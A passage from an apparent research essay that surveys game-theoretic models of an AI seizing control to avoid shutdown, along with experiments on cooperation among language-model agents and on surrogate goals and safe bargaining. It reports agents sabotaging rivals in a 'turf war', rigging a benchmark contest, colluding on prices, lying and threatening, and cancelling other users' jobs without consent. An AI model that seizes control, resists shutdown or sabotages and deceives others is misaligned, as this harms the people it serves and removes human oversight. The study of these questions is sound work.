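*C* < *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)).

For a patient AI with *γ* = 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown per period, the right-hand side is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the AI would give up almost 49 periods' reward to be safe from shutdown. With *γ* = 0.9 and a 10 percent risk, it would give up only about 3.7. An AI with *γ* = 0.5 wouldn't seize control even if doing so were free and it faced a 50 percent risk of shutdown per period.

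Saklakov then adds a human authority that can trust the AI or try to shut it down before it acts. If seizing control would leave the AI worse off, and both sides know this, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium. Saklakov argues that if the AI would gain or break even, peace can't last, because the authority will expect a betrayal and act first.

In the model, an attempt to seize control always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *s*, and that people permanently shut the AI down if it fails. With *γ* = 0.99, *p* = 0.01 and a cost of 1, seizing control is worth 99*s* − 1. That beats cooperating only if *s* is above about 52 percent, so good security could keep even a very patient AI peaceful.

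The model also leaves out deals, because it treats the risk of shutdown as fixed and so people can't offer to lower it. If they credibly cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the patient AI would give up only about 8 periods' reward to escape it, instead of almost 49. If they promised never to shut it down, it would have no reason to seize control, even if it could do so without giving up any reward. But people would then give up their main protection, and the AI might want more than safety. A paperclip maximiser that could double its output by taking over the world's factories would gain by doing so even if nobody threatened to switch it off.

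Saklakov's model assumes that an *aligned* AI, one whose goals fit with human interests, incurs an enormous penalty for seizing control, so it never does. The model doesn't show how developers could build such an AI, or how people could tell that they had. It also includes only one AI and one human authority, whereas real people disagree about what they want from AI.

### Differing values among people

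Carlsmith argues that people who fear AIs with different values should notice how much human values differ too. Yudkowsky has argued that a future would be worthless if it lacked even one important part of what people value. In such a future, for example, people might spend eternity repeating a single perfect experience, or live in a simulation without contact with reality. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with such futures. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and with unlimited power they might fill the universe with bliss. Negative utilitarians want only to end suffering, so with the same power they might leave the universe empty. If small differences in values matter this much, people are "paperclippers" relative to each other.

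Carlsmith considers it optimistic to guess that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. People have never needed a shared utility function to live together, and they are protected from one another's ideals largely because nobody has absolute power. Carlsmith therefore sees the danger from AI as partly a problem of the balance of power. Having many AIs instead of one would not solve it if none of them cared about people and people had no power.

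One commenter objected that if adding powerful agents with other values always made people worse off, population growth would too. The objection works against the claim that different values are bad in themselves. But population growth differs from adding AIs, because new people arrive as babies, grow up among their neighbours and need the same air and food. The commenter accepted that AIs could be more dangerous if they were warlike, outside human culture or allied against people.

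To find out which differences matter, Carlsmith imagines a group of people who love paperclips. They are kind and obey the law, but they spend all their spare money filling their garages with paperclips. Liberal societies already tolerate stamp collectors, unusual religions and people who watch bad television all day, so these societies would have no reason to interfere with the paperclip lovers. They do have reason to stop anyone who kills or steals, whatever that person's goals are.

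The case becomes harder if the paperclip lovers are also unusually productive. They trade honestly and make everyone richer, but they gradually come to own most of the world and turn most of the reachable universe into paperclips. Everyone else stays safe and has plenty of room to live as they like. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but doesn't think it would justify the kind of force people may use against an invader. People could compete with the paperclip lovers for unclaimed land without going to war.

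Carlsmith concludes that if people share the world with peaceful AIs that have interests of their own, different values alone are not a good enough reason to deny those AIs any influence. This tolerance would not extend to AIs that wanted to murder people or torture others in private. Tolerance also has practical benefits, since people who feel secure in what they own waste less fighting over it.

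Carlsmith doesn't predict that AIs will behave like the paperclip lovers, who respect other people's property even when they could easily take it. An AI without this restraint would respect property only while taking it was more trouble than it was worth.

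## From 2024: experiments with AI agents that act for different people

Carlsmith's paperclip lovers are imaginary, but people already use AI agents to book appointments, order meals and write software. These agents run on language models and use tools such as calendars and online shops on behalf of a *principal*, the person or organisation they act for. Such an agent need not want anything for itself. It resembles the lawyers in Parfit's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, who each did their best for a client and left both clients worse off. If two people want the last appointment of the day, their agents have conflicting aims even if both agents are unselfish.

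Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, imagine agents delivering medical aid after an earthquake. A charity's agent wants to help the neediest people first, two governments' agents each put their own citizens first, and a transport company's agent wants to keep costs down. They all want the aid to arrive, but they would send it to different places. Experiments can show whether such agents find a compromise or waste what they are trying to share.

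### Fishing in one lake

Much of this work builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues presented in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to the 100-ton limit, so each agent can take 10 tons a month forever. If each takes 12, they leave 40 tons, which grow to 80. The next month they leave 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month they catch all the remaining fish.

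The agents could talk after each catch, and their instructions encouraged neither greed nor cooperation. The best of fifteen models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, preserved the shared resource for a full year in 53 percent of runs, and most models never did. Piatti and colleagues concluded that most of the agents had failed to work out the long-term effects of their catches. A purely selfish agent that planned ahead would also have wanted the fish to last, so these failures don't show that the agents were greedy. But when the researchers added a greedy newcomer, instructed to maximise its own profit, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 33 percent.

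Researchers have since varied who holds power in such groups. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) added elected leaders, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gave one agent the right to seize everything left in the pool. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews research showing that more capable models do not reliably cooperate more. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that six recent models all defected in dilemmas they faced only once, though contracts and mediators helped them cooperate.

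### One agent for everyone, or one each

Those studies mostly count the points that agents score in a game. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured what users would get. They compared a *coordinator*, one agent that served every user, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The agents could exchange messages in some teams but not in others. The study covered 77 scenarios in four environments and up to five models: Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra from OpenAI, and Qwen3.8-max from Alibaba.

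In 25 of the scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models produce. In one, four researchers wanted to run jobs that would take a total of 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. Nadia needed test results for a decision on Monday about launching a product. Viktor wanted ten experiments for a paper, though the later ones would add less than the first few. Omar's routine checks could be cut short, and Rosa was happy to wait until Friday.

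A sensible plan would be to finish all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's, which would take 99 million tokens. But every job started automatically. If nobody stopped any of them, they would use up the budget in about five hours, before any had finished.

The table shows the value of the completed work as a percentage of what the best possible plan would have achieved, averaged over these scenarios.

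| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Coordinator** | 64 | 32 |
| **Team that could talk** | 30 | 12 |
| **Silent team** | 7 | 2 |

Larger teams did worse, partly because many of their agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66 percent of Sonnet 5 agents took some action, but only 10 percent did in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82 to 25 percent. Larger teams also started later and spent more on jobs that never finished.

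The rules let any agent cancel any job. GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other users' jobs without the consent of those users' agents between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Sonnet 5 judged whether an agent had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones.

Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. This makes sense, because somebody had to stop some jobs for others to finish. Similarly, the altruistic drivers in the earlier congestion example stayed on their detours because the first step towards a better arrangement would have hurt someone. Still, a user whose job disappears overnight has reason to complain, even if the group gets more done.

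The best remedy for the Claude teams was a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it gave advice that the other agents were told to follow. Every version beat the leaderless teams, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Leads told to rank jobs strictly by value even beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight users. That comparison slightly favors the leads, because the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

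Teams did not always need a lead. In three other scenarios, four users each wanted a software fix in a release, but there was too little time to test them all. Opus 5 teams achieved 81 percent of the best possible value, compared with 92 percent for the coordinator. Once the agents knew the release manager's order of priority, teams with a lead reached 97 percent, and teams without one did about as well.

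### Urgent patients and shared orders

In another 24 scenarios, between 17 and 52 patients or their relatives called a fully booked clinic. An agent had to move another patient's routine appointment to fit in an urgent patient. Paliskara and colleagues counted a success if the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the other patient got a new one. The facts that made a case urgent came in a single call in half the scenarios and were spread over several calls in the other half. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for teams that could talk.

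| Model | Coordinator, one call | Team, one call | Coordinator, scattered | Team, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3 | 71.1 | 84.6 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9 | 89.6 | 70.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1 | 82.5 | 76.3 | 67.9 |

Lack of information explains only part of the gap. In 80 percent of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed a patient whose facts were scattered, at least one agent had all of those facts by the end. The agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents tended to offer a place on a waiting list, advice on self-care or a referral to the emergency department. These agents failed their patients by giving in too easily rather than by fighting.

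Sending messages did not help much either. Opus 5 teams that could not message each other succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for teams that could, though the agents without messaging could still read shared notes about patients.

With better instructions, the teams outperformed coordinators that lacked them. The researchers told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to make the booking before ending the call. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for coordinators without these instructions. For Sonnet 5, the teams' rate rose from 65.3 to 91.8 percent, compared with 74.2 percent for coordinators.

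In the last 25 scenarios, groups of people ordered food or booked a restaurant or a trip together. One member of each group made a special request, such as to eat early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In almost every team, someone sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before the message arrived.

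Letting only a lead place the order made little difference here. When the failed Opus 5 runs were repeated with this restriction, 47 percent succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they were repeated unchanged. With a rule that stopped an agent from ordering until it had read all its messages, 73 percent succeeded. In most team runs, at least one agent also overrode the request, for example by removing a dish someone had asked for, but the study does not establish that this caused the gap.

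### Competing requests or poor coordination

The users wanted 288 million tokens' worth of work but had 100 million tokens, so some losses were unavoidable however well the agents cooperated. The scores exclude these losses because they compare each result with the best plan the budget allowed. Opus 5's coordinator still scored 36 points below that plan, though it had no other agent to conflict with. Dividing the work among agents that could talk to each other lowered the score by another 34 points.

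Poor coordination seems to be a larger problem than loyalty to different users. Loyalty could explain those 34 points if each agent had protected its own user's jobs at everyone else's expense, but an agent that never acts isn't protecting anyone's jobs. In the other environments, instructions or a simple rule recovered much of the loss even though each agent still acted for its own user. The team leads are weaker evidence that coordination is the larger problem, because they settled the users' competing claims as well as organising the work.

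By contrast, the agents in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) shared a goal. A project manager and eight programmers, all Claude agents, wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Nobody could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

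With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview teams were only 3 points less safe than a single agent. Doing well on one task therefore did not guarantee doing well on another.

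The researchers blame much of the sepsis gap on *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to leave a problem alone when someone else might deal with it. Psychologists have studied it in bystanders at emergencies since the 1960s. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix it if they noticed. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points when the researchers compared runs that were alike in whether agents tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

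Neither reviews by other agents nor a group chat reliably helped. The most effective remedy was for the manager to write down safety requirements for the whole system and make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with authority to change anyone's code. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of single agents.

The teams' programs also saved money by treating fewer patients. But none of the agents on these teams served rival users. Agents can leave important work undone even when they all have the same goal, so the inactivity in the token-budget teams may not come from their users' competing requests.

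### Negotiating over shared supplies

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) measured the two kinds of loss separately by varying how much two agents' goals clashed. Each agent had private projects that needed materials such as wood and stone from a common supply. The agents exchanged up to five messages each, then chose what to buy without seeing the other's choice. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any material, both got nothing. They played four rounds.

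Suppose each agent could earn 100 if it had the supply to itself. In some games both could earn this at once, for a total of 200. In others, the most they could earn together was 160 or 100. The table applies the agents' average results to these numbers.

| Best possible total | Total with messages | Total without messages |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 174 | 114 |
| 160 | 120 | 46 |
| 100 | 63 | 18 |

The best possible total is 200 when the agents' goals don't clash and 100 when they do, and no negotiation could recover the difference. Poor coordination lowers the total by 26 when goals don't clash. When they do, it lowers the total by 37, even if the agents can talk. Clashing goals therefore leave agents less to gain and also make them lose a larger share of it, 37 percent compared with 13.

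Each model could find the best plan when it had all the information and worked alone, so arithmetic was not the problem. Agents often split materials equally even when their projects needed different amounts, and stuck to early proposals that served neither of them well. Some agreed on a division and then bought something else. In a few of these cases the agent seemed to forget its own proposal. In others it dropped the deal after noticing a more profitable purchase, and only these cases resemble a broken promise between rational rivals.

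Yao and colleagues then showed one pair of models each other's projects in full. The models' earnings rose from about 80 to 85 percent of the maximum, and wasteful equal splits fell from 5 percent of rounds to 1.7 percent. But the models found the best plan no more often than before, broke agreements about as often, and were twice as likely to repeat a poor plan. Private information therefore explains only some of these failures.

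Taking turns would often have been a fair solution, with one agent getting more in one round and the other in the next. Agents took turns for all four rounds in only 2 percent of the games that repeated the same projects. The study used small or older models such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the strongest models of late 2026 may negotiate better.

### Altruistic and fair agents

Some models behave more altruistically than others without special training. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, placed 225 agents in nine neighbourhoods with room for 50 each. Agents were happiest in a half-full neighbourhood and disliked an empty one more than a crowded one. The researchers told them to consider both their own satisfaction and everyone's total.

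Suppose one neighbourhood has 20 residents with a satisfaction of 0.8 each, and another has 30 with 0.9 each. If a resident moves from the first to the second, their satisfaction rises from 0.8 to 0.88. But the 19 left behind drop to 0.76 and the 30 new neighbours drop to 0.88, so total satisfaction falls by 1.28.

Li and colleagues found two types of model. "Adaptive Egoists", such as OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, put their own satisfaction first and reached about 86 percent of the best possible total. "Altruistic Optimizers", such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, often accepted a loss for the group and reached the best possible total. Adding a public message board raised o1-mini's result to 93 percent, after agents posted appeals to keep the neighbourhoods balanced. It barely changed o3-mini's result.

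The altruists did well here partly because all 225 agents had the same tastes and the same idea of the common good, like Hume's generous neighbours. The study therefore doesn't test what happens when altruists disagree, for example when one wants more clinics and another wants more schools.

Selfishness can make conflict worse. In *Why Are We Moral?*, a 2025 simulation of moral evolution, agents instructed to survive and reproduce sometimes attacked others with the same instructions, whom they saw as rivals. Identical selfish agents would be expected to treat each other this way if they were competing for the same food. Agents with moral instructions formed a coalition.

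However, more altruism is not always better. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared groups of altruistic and selfish agents that lived off a shared resource. The altruists lasted longer in harsh conditions, but when food was plentiful they sometimes took so little that they starved.

In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) also built a concern for fairness into agents that learn by trial and error. The agents gathered apples in several games, including one where apples grew only if somebody left the orchard to clean a river. Agents that cared about both the others' rewards and equality earned more in total than ordinary learners and shared the rewards more evenly. These preferences encouraged them to clean the river out of altruism and to return the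 favour out of fairness.

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, worked out how much concern for others cooperation requires when agents also care about fairness. An agent adds the logarithm of its own payoff to *α* times the logarithm of the other's, so that a loss matters more to someone who has little. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent whose partner cooperates will do the same if *α* is at least

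(log *T* − log *R*)/(log *R* − log *S*).

For the two lobbying officials, *T* was 70, *R* was 50 and *S* was 20, so *α* must be at least 0.37. If the officials simply added up the money, they had to give the other cause a weight of at least two thirds. Fairness makes restraint easier because an official who values it is more reluctant to leave the other cause with only 20.

But it also makes an official more reluctant to accept 20. If the other official lobbies, then even if *α* is 1, an official who lobbies too gets the logarithm of 1,600 (40 × 40), and one who holds back gets the logarithm of 1,400 (20 × 70). Two fair-minded officials could therefore both hold back or both lobby, depending on what each expects of the other. Officials who gave both causes equal weight and added up the money would never lobby.

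### Agents with incompatible orders

In most of these experiments a reasonable compromise existed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a case in which no compromise could carry out everyone's orders. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed.

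The company calls the result a "turf war". Agents from every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their own software as a rival's. The agents mistook conflicting orders for hostility, and their distrust made the conflict worse, much as Hobbes would have expected.

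Of 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their malicious software and asked a person to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", referring to a hidden background program. But the Mythos models often locked their rivals out before agreeing to a truce, so greater ability did not simply make agents more peaceful.

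In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language made the program run fastest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won and the others gave up, which avoided the problem Powell raised about lotteries, that the loser may go on fighting. The outcome was less satisfactory for the losing agents' users, who had not agreed to the contest.

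Agents can also cooperate at other people's expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without private messages, they still matched one another's prices to the penny. Yet in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same moment. Being alike was not enough to make them cooperate, though some theories of rational choice suggest it could be.

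The turf war was the experiment closest to a deliberate fight, but even there the agents were fighting to carry out people's instructions. None of them needed the program for its own purposes, and they could end the conflict by asking a person which language to use. An AI that wanted steel for paperclips would have no such person to ask, so we can learn little from these results about how it would bargain.

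Training may also make agents more aggressive, one of the causes of conflict that Clifton feared. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation discusses a simulated business competition in which Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training in running a business and in resisting hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

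## Designing AI systems that can coexist with differing aims

The budget dispute continues even if the clinics official and the schools official each hand their work to a perfectly loyal AI assistant. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make the same point about organisations in *Full-Stack Alignment*. An AI that does exactly what its operator intends can still cause harm if the operator's goals clash with other people's.

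Researchers have therefore looked for remedies that work even if people and AI systems still want different things. Some help the two sides reach or keep a deal, and others only reduce the harm when the two sides fail to do so.

### Compromise and moral trade

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines two movements racing to build an AI that could control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each movement has a 50 percent chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

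The ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. The welfarists could therefore remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. Tomasik suggests that each side might then get 60. In Fearon's account of war, a deal is better than fighting because fighting wastes something. Here both sides gain 10 even if the race wastes nothing, because each gives up what it values least.

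Such a deal still favours the side that is more likely to win. Some agents would refuse any division. Tomasik gives the example of an agent that values a giant happy brain by the square of its size, and so would rather gamble on getting all available matter than be sure of half.

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes exchanges that are possible only because people's moral views differ. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. These gifts would cancel out, so Rebecca and Christopher agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. If each thinks a dollar does 30 percent as much good at Oxfam as in their own campaign, the trade is worth as much to each of them as an extra $600 for that campaign.

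The trade can still work if both sides are somewhat overconfident. If each side believes its own campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each thinks the original plan would leave its cause $500 ahead. Both would still prefer the trade, which is worth $600 to each of them. If they valued Oxfam at only 20 percent, the trade would be worth $400 and both would refuse.

People have tried such trades. In the American elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes, for example between Al Gore and Ralph Nader. Before the 2012 election, a website called Repledge planned to match Republican donations against Democratic ones and send the money to charity. It closed before any trades took place. Its founder had asked the Federal Election Commission for legal advice, but the commissioners split three to three.

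Ord thinks that lack of trust is the main obstacle to such deals. In another of his examples, Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty, and in return Paul gives up meat. They can check up on each other, or deposit money that they would lose by cheating. It is much harder to know what the other would have done without the deal. If Paul would have given up meat anyway, Victoria is paying for nothing, and Paul himself may not know whether he would have. This might be easier to check with AI systems, if a trading partner could run a copy of one with and without the offer and compare the results.

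A trade that pleases both parties can make things worse for everyone else, as when the AI sellers in Anthropic's experiment agreed on minimum prices. Ord expects most moral trades to help outsiders more than they harm them, but nothing guarantees this.

People who dislike each other's values may never look for a trade. In a 2016 study, the anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues asked people in ten societies, eight of them small and traditional, to judge a man who hits a weak person because he believes that toughening people up is praiseworthy. On average, people judged this more harshly than simply hurting someone on purpose. The study tested only one such belief, but it suggests that good intentions may not protect altruists from each other's anger. They may come to see each other as rival teams, ignore good arguments from the other side, and fail even at aims they share. Friendship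 can reduce this friction, although friends may overlook an important disagreement.

### Surrogate goals

Some disputes will still lead to threats, and a *surrogate goal* limits the damage when someone carries out a threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Baumann named it a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

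Suppose a criminal threatens to burn down a clinic worth 50 unless the AI acting for the clinics official pays 20. The AI pays nine times in ten, and when it doesn't, the criminal burns the clinic. On average, the official loses 18 in payments and 5 in burned clinics per threat.

Now the official makes the AI care just as much about preventing something harmless. In Baumann's example, the AI wants to stop anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. The criminal can then threaten to make the sphere rather than burn the clinic. The AI still pays nine times in ten, but the tenth time the criminal makes the sphere and leaves the clinic alone. The official's average loss falls from 23 to 18. If making the sphere costs the same as burning the clinic, the criminal does as well as before.

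A surrogate goal does not remove the reason to make threats, because the criminal still collects the payments. It works only if the AI responds to a threat to create the sphere as it would to a threat against the clinic. If the AI paid only half the time to prevent the sphere, the criminal would go back to threatening the clinic. If it always paid, threats would become more profitable and the official would face more of them. An AI could instead vow never to give in, but Baumann warns that threateners might punish it to discourage such vows. Threateners lose nothing when an AI adopts a surrogate goal, so they have no reason to punish it for doing so.

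Several practical problems remain:

- The goal must not distract the AI from its ordinary work, which is why Baumann chose an object that almost never exists.
- The criminal must believe that the AI cares about spheres. But an AI that does care has a reason to hide it, because the news would attract threats. Baumann suggests announcing the goal before adopting it, or building it in from the start.
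- A threat to the clinic also frightens its patients and staff, who don't care about spheres. A criminal who wanted to put pressure on all of them would still choose the clinic.
- The two sides may not know how attractive each threat is to the threatener, an obstacle that Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, discusses under the heading of private information.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

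In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (April 2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues reported the first experiments with surrogate goals in language models. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead.

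The researchers compared four methods:

1. They explained surrogate goals in the model's instructions and told it to adopt one.
2. They *fine-tuned* the model, which means training it further on examples, so that it would respond to the surrogate threat as it had responded to the ordinary one.
3. They split the task into three steps. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then translated this into the ordinary threat, and finally responded to the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model did not know in the last step that the original threat was harmless.
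4. They used the same three steps, but fine-tuned the model to translate.

They sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. They also gave the models 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons, such as a bush fire, to check whether the new goal changed their behaviour there.

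| Method | Match between the two threats | Change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | much the worst | just over 5 percent, or more than 10 if the model could not reason first |
| Fine-tuning | best | about 9 percent |
| Three steps | close second | between 1 and 5 percent |

Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the three-step method because it has the fewest side effects. The instructions alone made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, mostly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. The three-step method had little or no effect on these scores. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, and gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

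The models were old by 2026 and could only give in or refuse, whereas a real target might call the police or warn its customers. The matching response to a surrogate threat is not obvious in those cases. The experiments also tested only the target, so it is still unknown whether threateners would believe in the surrogate goal and change their threats.

### Improving a dispute without predicting the winner

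A surrogate goal is one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a concept that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in a 2022 paper. A safe Pareto improvement leaves every agent at least as well off, however the dispute would have ended without it, so the agents can accept it even if they disagree about who would have won.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The table gives the first driver's payoff and then the second's.

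| Choices | Original game | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

An ordinary compromise, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves, might fail here. The toss is worth 3 to each driver, but a driver who is confident that the other will swerve expects 5 and will refuse it.

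Under the agreement, the drivers make binding promises about what to do for each pair of answers, and then each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. The improvement is possible because the second driver has a third option, conceding, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never concede without the agreement, since swerving always gives them more. But if the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands back 3, leaving the first with 5 and the second with 3. If both write "dare", they crash with a probability of five twelfths and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2 each.

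Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This is a positive rescaling, so it gives the drivers no new reason to be reckless. With or without the agreement, daring is the better choice for a driver if the probability that the other will dare is below one sixth. If both drivers think that probability is one tenth, both will dare, but each gets −2 with the agreement instead of −9 without it.

This kind of agreement cannot help in some disputes. When the paperclip AI and the staple AI each demanded 40 or 60 of the 100 tonnes of steel, they wasted steel only if both demanded 60. In every other case, one AI could gain only if the other lost, so the agreement would have to leave those results unchanged. A rescaling that does this has no effect, so the conflict would be as bad as before.

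Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outsider, acting rather like an insurer, can help even in most of these cases. Suppose the AIs multiply each payoff by 0.9 and add 6 tonnes. If their demands are compatible, they share 102 tonnes, and the insurer supplies the extra 2. If both demand 60, they don't fight. Each keeps 24 tonnes, instead of the 20 a fight would leave it, and the insurer gets the other 52. Neither AI does worse than it would without the insurer, and the insurer profits on average if the chance of a clash is above one in 27.

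DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, also study programs that can renegotiate, switching to an outcome both sides prefer when their original choices would clash. All these arrangements address miscoordination but rely on agents that can make binding promises. Clifton also suggests giving the people who supervise AIs a manual on which ways of reasoning about commitments to encourage, so that early systems don't lock themselves into catastrophic demands.

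### Sharing secrets on conditions

Private information can cause a fight when an agent can't prove its strength without losing it. Say the schools AI has a 0.6 chance of winning a campaign for the whole budget of 100, thanks to a secret plan. Its rival puts the chance at 0.3. A campaign would cost each side 10, so the schools AI expects 50 from fighting. The rival expects 60, so it will offer schools at most 40. If the schools AI revealed its plan, the rival would prepare for it and the chance would fall to 0.3, so the schools AI keeps the plan secret and fights.

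*Conditional disclosure* avoids this. The rival first commits to dividing the budget according to the true odds, and to not using what it learns in any other way. The schools AI then proves its strength, and they split the budget 60–40. A campaign would have left them with 50 and 30. The rival takes no risk by agreeing in advance, because if the schools AI's true chance of winning were 0.3, the rival would get 70, more than the 60 it expected from a campaign.

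Clifton reports that agents who can disclose secrets on such conditions, and keep their commitments, always have an equilibrium in which they waste nothing. If private information still makes them fight, it must be because they can't disclose it in this way. A government, for example, can't forget an enemy's battle plan after reading it. AIs could leave the inspection to copies of themselves, as described earlier, though both sides would have to trust the computer running the copies.

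### Contracts between AI agents

Contracts address commitment problems. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, July 2026) tested them in CT-Bench, a game for two AI agents on a small board of red and blue squares. To enter a square, a player gives up a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help to cross the board. A player who gets across scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and one who doesn't scores nothing.

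The players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing made them keep their word. On average across six models, they broke 32 percent of these promises. The rate was 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94 percent for the smaller of two Qwen models.

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, a program listed the squares each player would pay for and enforced the list. This raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. In another version, a judge model reread the players' conversation before each move and decided whether their agreement covered it.

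On boards where both players needed help, both got across in 61 percent of games without a contract, 79 percent with the automatic contract, and 46 percent with the plain-language contract. Both types of contract covered about 1.3 of the two squares each player needed, so the difference between them did not come from the terms. But players with a plain-language contract were more likely to treat it as sufficient, and arranged fewer of the extra trades they still needed.

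Contracts worked less well on boards where the red player could cross alone. The automatic contract raised the blue player's average score by 68 percent but made no significant difference to the red player's. A better deal was often possible. If the red player can score 70 alone, it loses 5 points by giving up one chip, which can take the blue player from 0 to 75. If the blue player gave it 20 points in return, the red player would have 85 and the blue player 55, so both would gain.

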